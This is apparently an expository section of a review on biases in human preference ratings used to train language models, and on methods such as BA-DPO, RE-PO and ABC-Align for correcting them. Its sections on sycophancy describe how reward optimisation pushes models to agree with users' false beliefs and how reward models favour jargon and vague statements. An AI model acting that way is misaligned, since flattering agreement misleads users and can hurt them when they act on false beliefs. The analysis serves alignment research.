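| First group's part of the pool | Share for A | Best reward gap | Change in odds at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.62 | 0.49 | × 134 |
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.20 | × 7 |
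| 30% | 0.41 | −0.36 | ÷ 38 |

The majority preference flips when the first group makes up 43% of the pool. Each of these shares is correct for its own pool, so whether 0.62 is biased depends on the population the model is meant to serve. Hiring more raters through the same channel won't bring the share closer to that population's. Even a pool with the same mix of groups as that population gives only an average, which hides how much the groups disagree.

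Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured such differences in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* by having 1,095 participants from the United States and Germany rate answers to prompts about gender. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did.

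Ali and colleagues fine-tuned models with DPO on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. Models trained on liberal participants' ratings scored 5.0 percentage points better than those trained on conservative participants' ratings. The gap was 4.7 points for White over Black participants and 3.4 points for female over male participants. A better score means that a model was less toxic or more emotionally aware, by a standard that the groups may not share. Members of the same group also disagreed a great deal, so matching the pool of raters to census figures would fix only part of the problem.

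Training on all the ratings reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on the majority rating. This is consistent with the argument for keeping minority votes, although the raters scored single answers instead of choosing between two.

### Which way do raters lean?

The best-known bias that raters share is toward longer answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier work showing that longer answers are overrepresented among the winners in preference datasets. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 29,347 ratings by 1,396 people who had first said what they valued in an AI's answers. Length, formatting and refusal language, which the survey never mentioned, were at least as closely related to the ratings as text measures of the qualities it did mention. Raters who had asked for shorter answers in their comments gave length less weight,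 so the bias varies between raters. The paper also cites evidence that people judge assertive answers to be more factual than they are.

These associations don't prove a bias, because a longer answer may really be more useful. From the votes alone, we can estimate only the sum of logit(p) and the tilt, so separating the two requires other information.

A shared tilt toward answers that agree with the user is hard to measure. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how strongly each answer in three preference datasets validated the user's claims. Most often, the two answers in a pair received the same grade. In the remaining pairs, raters preferred the more agreeable answer 59% of the time in Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data and in Chatbot Arena (votes from the site later renamed LMArena), but only 52% of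 the time in Community Alignment, which has annotators in five countries. If the tilt explained the whole departure from 50%, it would add roughly 0.35 to the reward gap in the first two datasets and 0.10 in Community Alignment.

Much of this preference for agreement is probably legitimate, however, since it was often strongest where the user was right. Invalid moral claims, such as a user's unfair account of a quarrel, are more telling. For these, the more agreeable answer's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 23 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and by 3 points in the Anthropic data, but it lost slightly more often than it won in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement depends on who votes, what they vote on, and what instructions they are given.

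Experiments provide more direct evidence that users prefer answers that agree with them. In two preregistered studies with 1,604 participants, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality and placed more trust in the model that gave them. In one of the studies, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives. Many preference votes also come from people judging answers to their own questions.

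A reward model that fits soft labels well reproduces the full tilt in the raters' votes, but a real network may exaggerate it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared people with four reward models on answers altered to contain more of a given feature. The models favored jargon and vague statements considerably more than people did.

### From biased votes to a sycophantic model

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, follow this bias from the votes to the trained model. They study prompts in which the user expresses a false belief. For each prompt, they divide the possible answers into those that endorse the belief and those that correct it. Their bias statistic averages the logit over pairs with one answer of each kind:

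B = E[logit P(agreeing answer ≻ correcting answer)]

If the votes follow the Bradley–Terry model and the reward model fits them exactly, B equals the average reward of the agreeing answers minus the average reward of the correcting answers. The tilt model above gives the same result, but here the bias can differ from pair to pair.

When the votes don't follow Bradley–Terry, a weaker bound holds: the reward difference is at least B − e/(d(1 − d)), where e is the average error of the fitted shares on these pairs and all the shares lie between d and 1 − d. With shares between 0.1 and 0.9, a B of 0.12 guarantees a positive difference only if the average error is below about 0.011. Few reward models are that accurate, so in practice the theorem guarantees little when biases are small.

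Another theorem covers the training of the language model. Under weak optimisation, meaning a large β, sycophancy rises if agreement and reward have a positive covariance across the reference model's answers. For a single prompt, this means that agreeing answers have the higher average reward. (Shapira and colleagues write β for the inverse of the quantity used here, so their small β is a large one in this notation.)

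The average reward can be misleading at the values of β that developers normally use. Suppose nine of ten equally likely agreeing answers each win 60% of the votes against every correction, and the tenth is such crude flattery that it wins only 1%. Agreeing answers then win 54% of the votes on average, but B is −0.09 because the tenth answer has a logit of −4.6. Optimisation reduces agreement in this example only if β is above about 10. At β = 0.1, the crude answer almost disappears, the other nine gain, and the odds of agreement rise by a factor of about 52. Shapira and colleagues also give an exact condition that covers such cases by comparing the average of e^(r/β) between agreeing answers and corrections.

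Their experiments start with three public reward models of 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, all already trained on human comparisons. They took factual questions to which the user adds a wrong guess or an unjustified challenge, and had language models write 64 answers agreeing with the user and 64 correcting the user for each question. The reward models then scored the answers. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on about 30–40% of the prompts.

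Next, they sampled several answers from another model and kept the one with the highest reward. On prompts where the reward favored agreement, sycophancy increased with the number of samples, and on other prompts it decreased. The same model was also more sycophantic after PPO training than before.

These results support the claim that optimisation amplifies whatever earns higher reward. The experiments didn't measure votes, so only the proofs support the claim that biased votes caused agreement to earn higher reward. Style may also explain part of the reward difference, because one set of answers was written under instructions to be supportive and the other under instructions to be accurate. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models may simply score an encouraging tone higher.

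One conjecture is that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because that person may share the mistake. Chatbot Arena works this way, and its users' large preference for agreement with invalid moral claims fits the conjecture. But the three datasets differ in many other ways, so a proper test would need both the prompt's author and strangers to judge the same pairs of answers.

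### Inconsistent raters who see less harm

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give evidence against the assumption, usually made by noise-corrected losses, that careless votes favor neither option. They compared the scores each person gave to nearly identical items. The scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in 20% of the comparisons in PRISM, a dataset of rated chatbot answers, and in 36% of those in PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated two differently worded requests for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 and 0.

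In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half. The correlation between a rater's inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. Removing the highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of the prompts. Age, politics and other recorded traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer couldn't have screened these raters out in advance.

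The inconsistent raters may not be more lenient about harm. Someone who answers at random on a scale from 0 to 100 averages about 50, which looks lenient if most of the prompts are harmful. A rater who scores almost everything above 90 can't vary much between answers. Either effect could produce a negative correlation. Removing any large group of raters would also change some close verdicts, so only part of the 18.6% may reflect a difference in which way the raters lean.

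For training, the cause of a shared lean matters less than its effect. Careless answers that shift the ratings of every harmful prompt towards "less harmful" don't cancel out across prompts, so a model trained on the average rating learns a more permissive standard. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing or down-weighting careless raters produces a better reward model.

Some systematic errors in ratings don't affect comparisons between answers. In simulations from *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues, 2025), a model trained to predict ratings coped better with random noise than with raters who scored everything up to two points too high or too low. Such an offset cancels when two answers are compared, because it shifts both scores equally. A bias changes the reward gap only if it shifts the two scores by different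 amounts.

### Raters under strain

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that working conditions can also cause a shared bias. Raters who spend weeks reading about abuse, suicide or violence may come to prefer answers that validate the user's feelings first and leave practical advice for later. If affected raters cast a fraction s of the votes, and their probability of choosing such an answer rises by δ, the answer's vote share rises by sδ. With s = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, the increase is 0.03, the shift used throughout this section.

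The shift would be the same size whether the affected raters worked together or had never met. Shared conditions would only make the estimate less precise. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the estimate would be as precise as one from about 48 independent votes.

All these numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured s, δ or the correlation for preference raters. Most evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, which often use the same kinds of contractors. The formulas hold under their assumptions, but they show only what would happen if strain changed people's votes.

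The proposed pilot study wouldn't settle this either, because it would measure the emotional style of three successive versions of one open model, Tulu 3 8B, and the differences between them could have many causes. The most direct prediction is that a rater's preference for validating answers grows with exposure to distressing material. Testing it requires each rater's votes and work history, which companies rarely publish. A company with these records could give raters the same pairs before and after a period of work with such material, do the same with a control group that did other tasks, and check whether the two groups' vote shares diverge.

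## Can biased vote shares be corrected?

A developer can correct a biased vote share only by using information beyond the votes, because in the votes alone, a bias that all raters share looks exactly like a real preference. Depending on the method, that information may be the raters' identities, features of the pairs, a small trusted sample or statistics about the population.

### What the votes determine

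Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, work out what votes can and can't reveal about a shared lean. Their model gives each rater k a bias θₖ towards answers with some attribute, such as being long. Rater k prefers A to B with probability

σ(z + θₖd)

where d is 1 if only A has the attribute, −1 if only B has it, and 0 otherwise. This is the tilt from the previous section, with a separate strength for each rater.

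Suppose three raters judge many pairs of answers that differ only in length, and their log-odds of choosing the longer one are 0.2, 0.5 and 1.1. Each row of the table predicts exactly these votes:

| Explanation | Reward gap for length | Bias of rater 1 | Bias of rater 2 | Bias of rater 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length has no value | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Raters are unbiased on average | 0.6 | −0.4 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
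| Length makes answers worse | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 |

For each rater, the votes determine only the sum of the reward gap and that rater's bias. In every row, rater 3's bias towards length is 0.6 greater than rater 2's. Ferrara and colleagues prove that this holds in general. Adding a constant to the reward of every answer with the attribute, and subtracting it from every rater's bias, leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The votes do determine the differences between raters' biases if a chain of shared comparisons links the raters, counting only pairs where exactly one answer has the attribute.

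Collecting more votes can't show which row is right. The choice matters because, at β = 0.1, the odds of a long answer rather than a short one are about 400 times higher under the second row than under the first.

If a developer knew that all raters had the same bias θ, correcting a soft label would be easy. The best reward gap would be logit(p) − θd. For example, if the longer answer had a vote share of 0.53 and the bias was 0.12, the gap would be zero. Every fractional label would still have a finite gap.

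### Bias-Adjusted DPO

Bias-Adjusted DPO (BA-DPO) learns each rater's bias during training, and the developer discards the biases afterwards. The loss for a vote by rater k is −log σ(z + θₖd), where the winner is listed first. Suppose z is 0 and a rater's bias towards long answers is 1. If the long answer wins, the vote pushes the gap with a weight of 0.27, compared with 0.5 in DPO, because the bias already explains part of the result. If the short answer wins, the weight is 0.73.

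The table shows why this loss has no unique optimum. The outcome therefore depends on how fast each part learns. The biases and the reward gaps all start at zero, but the biases have their own, much higher learning rate and absorb most of the shared preference for the attribute before the language model can learn it. As a result, the trained model produces the attribute about as often as the reference model did. Ferrara and colleagues acknowledge that this depends on the training dynamics, and in their calibration runs a higher learning rate for the language model made it change faster than the bias term. BA-DPO treats nearly all of the shared preference for the attribute as bias, without estimating how much of it is actually bias.

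They first tested it on biases they had created themselves. They added signatures to UltraFeedback answers, with first names typical of women or men and of Black or White Americans. Sixty simulated raters then voted with known biases, averaging about 1 in log-odds for each attribute. The table shows the probability that the trained model signs with each kind of name:

| Model | Training | Woman-coded name | Black-coded name |
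|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Reference | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | DPO | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | BA-DPO | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reference | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DPO | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | BA-DPO | 0.49 | 0.56 |

BA-DPO removed 81–95% of the shift that DPO caused. A reward model scored BA-DPO's answers about as highly as DPO's, and BA-DPO's KL divergence from the reference model was about a third lower than DPO's.

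The result of 0.61 shows how precise a correction has to be. On pairs that differed only in the name, the votes implied a lean of 0.70 towards Black-coded names, and the learned bias settled between 0.62 and 0.68. If 0.05 of the lean stays in the reward, it turns an even split into 62% at β = 0.1.

These figures come from a version with a single bias for all raters. A version with a separate bias for each rater estimated those biases well (correlations of 0.95 and 0.98 with the true values) and predicted individual votes better. But it produced almost the same language model, because the language model isn't given the raters' identities. Rater identities help a developer audit the raters, but here they did little to remove the shared lean.

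BA-DPO fails when the developer overlooks an attribute. When Ferrara and colleagues declared only the names' gender coding, BA-DPO removed 28% of the gender bias and left the racial bias at 0.99. The model had moved towards the names of Black women, which carried both attributes.

They also used the real votes in MultiPref, and counted an answer as long if it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other. When one answer was long, it won 73% of the time. DPO lengthened the smaller model's answers from 289 to 385 tokens, and BA-DPO lengthened them to 335–341. The right length is unknown, so they also checked whether the model predicted votes better on pairs that differed in length than on other pairs. The difference was 13 percentage points for DPO and at most 2 for BA-DPO. R-DPO, which penalizes length directly, kept answers to 311 tokens but pushed the difference to −4 points, which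 suggests it had started to favor short answers. This check is imperfect because the two kinds of pair may not be equally hard to predict.

A developer who knows how often the attribute should appear can use that rate to choose the missing constant. Ferrara and colleagues did this for the names by training the biased DPO model further on its own answers, with a fixed offset in the loss and no new votes. The probabilities fell from 0.96 and 0.99 to 0.50 and 0.47. An even split is a natural target for names, but length has no such target.

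### Estimating each rater's reliability

*RE-PO* uses rater identities to estimate how often each rater is right. It assumes that every pair has a noise-free preference, which rater k reports correctly with probability ηₖ. If the model gives the recorded winner a probability of s, the chance that the vote is correct is

w = ηₖs/(ηₖs + (1 − ηₖ)(1 − s))

RE-PO then uses w as the label in soft cross-entropy and sets each rater's new reliability to the average w of their votes. For a rater with reliability 0.9, w is 0.9 if the model gives each answer a 50% probability. If the model gives the recorded winner only 5%, w falls to 0.32 and the label favors the other answer.

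The paper proves that the estimated reliabilities converge to the true ones if the model's probabilities already match the noise-free preferences. That condition excludes the case where the model has learned a bias that most raters share. Suppose the shorter answer is better in a whole class of pairs, but 80% of raters always choose the longer one because of its length, while the other 20% always choose the shorter one. If the model first fits these votes with a reliability of 0.9 for everyone, the next update raises the estimated reliability of the 80% to 0.98 and lowers that of the 20% to 0.56. Further updates take these values to 1 and 0. RE-PO then reverses every vote from the 20%, so the worse answer's vote share of 0.8 becomes a preference probability of 1, which implies an infinite reward gap.

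The opposite solution, in which the careful raters have a reliability of 1 and the fooled ones 0, fits the votes equally well. RE-PO doesn't find it because it starts by assuming that every rater is right at least half the time. That assumption is sensible when raters click carelessly but wrong when most of them make the same mistake.

*RE-PO* reports gains of up to 7.0 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2, where Mistral-7B's length-controlled win rate rose from 28.5% under DPO to 35.5%. But the training data for these results had no rater identities, so the method treated all votes as coming from one person. Only the MultiPref test used real rater identities. Without them, the method amounts to the noise-aware likelihood with a learned flip rate, so the AlpacaEval 2 gains don't show that finding reliable raters helps. The 35.5% also came from an initial reliability guess of 0.9, while guesses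 of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.99 all gave about 31%.

### Mistakes that depend on the pair

A developer who doesn't know which rater cast each vote can look for patterns in the pairs. *When Human Preferences Flip* proposes Flipping-Aware DPO (FA-DPO), which replaces the constant flip rate of the noise-aware likelihood with a separate rate for each pair. A logistic regression predicts the rate from the answers' lengths, how improbable the text is under the model, and the model's own rewards. Training alternates between this regression and the language model. If the predicted flip rates are correct, the corrected loss has the same optimum as DPO on clean votes.

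The experiments simulated flips with a similar logistic model. With 40% of the labels flipped, Pythia-1B trained with this method ranked 98.8% of clean test pairs correctly on HH Golden, a version of Anthropic's dialogue data, compared with 62.0% for the next-best method. On UltraFeedback, the figures were 70.8% and 54.1%. If the flips had been random at that rate, such a complete recovery would have required far more data. But the simulation flipped a label whenever its computed flip probability was at least 0.8, so the errors followed a rule that the regression could learn and were probably more regular than real mistakes.

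FA-DPO also can't represent a tendency to favour longer answers. Its flip rate depends on the average length of the two answers and the size of the difference, but not on which answer is longer. Such flips leave an even split at 0.5, whatever their rate, so they can't account for raters who choose the longer of two equally good answers 53% of the time. To capture this tendency, the flip rate would have to depend on which answer the rater should have chosen, and the developer would again have to separate the bias from a real preference.

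### Adjusting for the context of a vote

Another approach is to adjust for the circumstances in which people voted. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, treat such circumstances as confounders, meaning factors that influence both the prompts and the votes. For Anthropic's data, the confounder is whether raters were looking for helpful or harmless answers. For the Reddit data, it is the subreddit. Their adjustment formula is

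adjusted share = Σ P(u) · P(A ≻ B | x, u)

where u is the context. Suppose 90% of voters in one community prefer A and 20% in another do, but nine tenths of the votes come from the first. The raw share is 0.83. Giving the communities equal weight lowers it to 0.55, and the best reward gap falls from 1.59 to 0.20.

The paper's training loss doesn't do this calculation. It inserts each context into the prompt in turn and trains the model to favor the recorded winner in all of them, even though the vote came from only one. In the example, the best prediction in every context would be the raw share of 0.83. A loss that matched the formula would train each context's prediction only on votes from that context, then average the predictions. Le and colleagues report that their method beats DPO, but an improvement under this loss can't show that the adjustment removed any bias.

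Even a correct adjustment requires the developer to have recorded every relevant confounder. If voters in all the communities prefer longer answers, averaging over communities doesn't remove that preference. The formula may also combine votes that should stay separate. For example, if some raters are instructed to look for helpful answers and others for harmless ones, an equal mixture of their votes may not be what anyone wants.

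### A small trusted sample

Ferrara and colleagues point out that a few votes from people known to be unbiased would determine the missing constant. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) develops a method for this kind of data, with many cheap labels from a biased source and a few trusted ones.

Suppose a cheap judge prefers the longer answer in 62% of 10,000 similar pairs. On a separate sample of 100 such pairs, it prefers the longer answer in 60%, but trusted raters do so in only 50%. The judge therefore overstates the share by about 0.10. Subtracting this error, a method called prediction-powered inference, gives 0.62 − 0.10 = 0.52 and reduces the implied reward gap from 0.49 to 0.08.

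The correction is right on average, but it is noisy when the trusted sample is small. ABC-Align adds two adjustable weights, a and b:

estimate = a · t + b · v + (1 − a − b) · u

Here t is the share from trusted labels, u is the share from cheap labels on the same pairs, and v is the share from cheap labels on the large set. With a = b = 1, the formula is the calculation above. ABC-Align applies the formula to the gradients of the loss at each training step. For pairs with the same gap, this is equivalent to applying it to the shares, because the slope of soft cross-entropy is linear in the label.

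If the cheap labels have a bias of B, the estimate has a bias of (1 − a)B, while b affects only the noise. When cheap labels are plentiful, the error is smallest at

a = B²/(B² + S/n)

where n is the number of trusted pairs and S is the variance in the trusted labels that the cheap labels don't explain. If preferences are close to evenly split and the two kinds of label have a correlation of 0.6, S is about 0.16. For a bias of 0.03, this gives:

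| Trusted pairs | Best a | Bias left in the share | Typical error | Typical error with a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.36 | 0.019 | 0.024 | 0.040 |
| 1,000 | 0.85 | 0.005 | 0.012 | 0.013 |
| 10,000 | 0.98 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

With 100 trusted pairs, the best estimate leaves almost two thirds of the bias in place, because a full correction would add more error through noise than it would remove.

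In training, n is the number of trusted pairs in a batch, which may be only a few dozen. A small n makes the method too tolerant of bias, as with confidence-aware label smoothing, and bias doesn't average out over many steps as noise does. Frankel and colleagues acknowledge that some bias persists and describe a variant that gradually removes it.

In their experiments, the labels from existing preference datasets served as the trusted ones. When trusted labels covered 5% of the data and the rest came from small reward models with their own biases, the trained reward model had these accuracies:

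| Source of cheap labels | Agreement with trusted labels | Trusted labels only | Both kinds, uncorrected | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 82% | 66% | 71% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 74% | 66% | 68% | 78% |
| GPT-2 Large | 66% | 66% | 64% | 73% |
| Untrained reward head | 50% | 66% | 55% | 71% |

The last row is puzzling because adding labels from an untrained reward head raised accuracy by five points over trusted labels alone. The head had not been trained on preferences, so some of the gain must come from another source, such as a regularising effect. In the DPO experiments, ABC-Align reached 72% accuracy with 5% trusted labels, against 64% for trusted labels alone, but the errors in the cheap labels were random flips. None of these experiments corrects a bias shared by human raters.

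The method requires trusted pairs drawn from the same distribution as the rest of the data, because a correction measured on medical questions may be wrong for jokes. The method also treats the trusted raters' judgement as the truth. If experts favour longer answers as much as the cheap raters do, the two sets of labels agree and the estimated bias is zero.

### Matching the raters to a population

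Population figures can help correct bias that comes from who is in the rater pool. In the earlier example, 90% of the first group and 20% of the second prefer A. If the first group casts 80% of the votes and the second casts 20%, the raw share for A is 0.76. If both groups are equally large in the target population, each vote from the first group should get a weight of 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and each from the second 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. The weighted share is then 0.55. Unequal weights reduce precision, so 1,000 votes weighted this way carry about as much information as 640 equally weighted ones.

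Sortition-weighted RLHF applies this idea to several traits at once. Sortition means choosing a panel by lottery, here with quotas for traits such as age, gender and region. The developer can train only on the votes of one such panel, or keep everyone's votes and weight each rater by their chance of being on a panel. For panels of a fixed size that give each member equal weight, the second option's training loss equals the average over all possible panels, so it doesn't depend on which panel happens to be drawn.

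Weighting assumes that the raters from each group vote like the rest of that group. Paid raters may differ from other people of the same age and politics, for example because they work under time pressure. A group with no raters can't be given any weight. Weighting corrects the mix of raters, but it can't remove a bias that all the groups share. If 53% of every group chooses the longer of two equally good answers, every weighting gives 53%.

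### Error or preference?

Every correction depends on someone deciding what counts as an error. The developer names the attribute in BA-DPO, picks the trusted raters in ABC-Align, and picks the population and quotas in sortition weighting. A preference for longer answers could be a mistake if raters take length as a sign of effort, or sensible if longer answers explain more.

A developer could help narrow this down by padding answers with sentences that add nothing and checking whether raters still prefer the longer version. The developer could then show raters their choices, point out the padding, and ask whether they stand by those choices. If most change their minds, their preference for length was an error by their own standards, and its size on the padded pairs is a reasonable estimate of θ. If they don't, a developer who removes the preference anyway is overriding the raters and needs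 a different justification.

Sometimes there is a reason to correct a bias that doesn't depend on what people prefer. A user may sincerely prefer an answer that confirms a false belief, even on reflection, but the belief is still false, and acting on it may hurt the user or others. The case for treating names in a signature equally rests on fairness, so it would hold even if every rater preferred one group's names. Neither argument applies to length, because the strongest reason to shorten an answer is usually that its reader would like it shorter.

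Ferrara and colleagues call the choice of which attribute to correct normative and recommend involving the people it affects. They also advise treating estimates of individual raters' biases as personal data. In practice the developer usually decides alone, and outsiders can't see the decision in the finished model. If the developer published the attributes, the size of each correction, and how often the model produced each attribute before and after, others could at least dispute the decision. Developers can also leave much of the choice about length to users by training the model to follow requests for shorter or longer answers.
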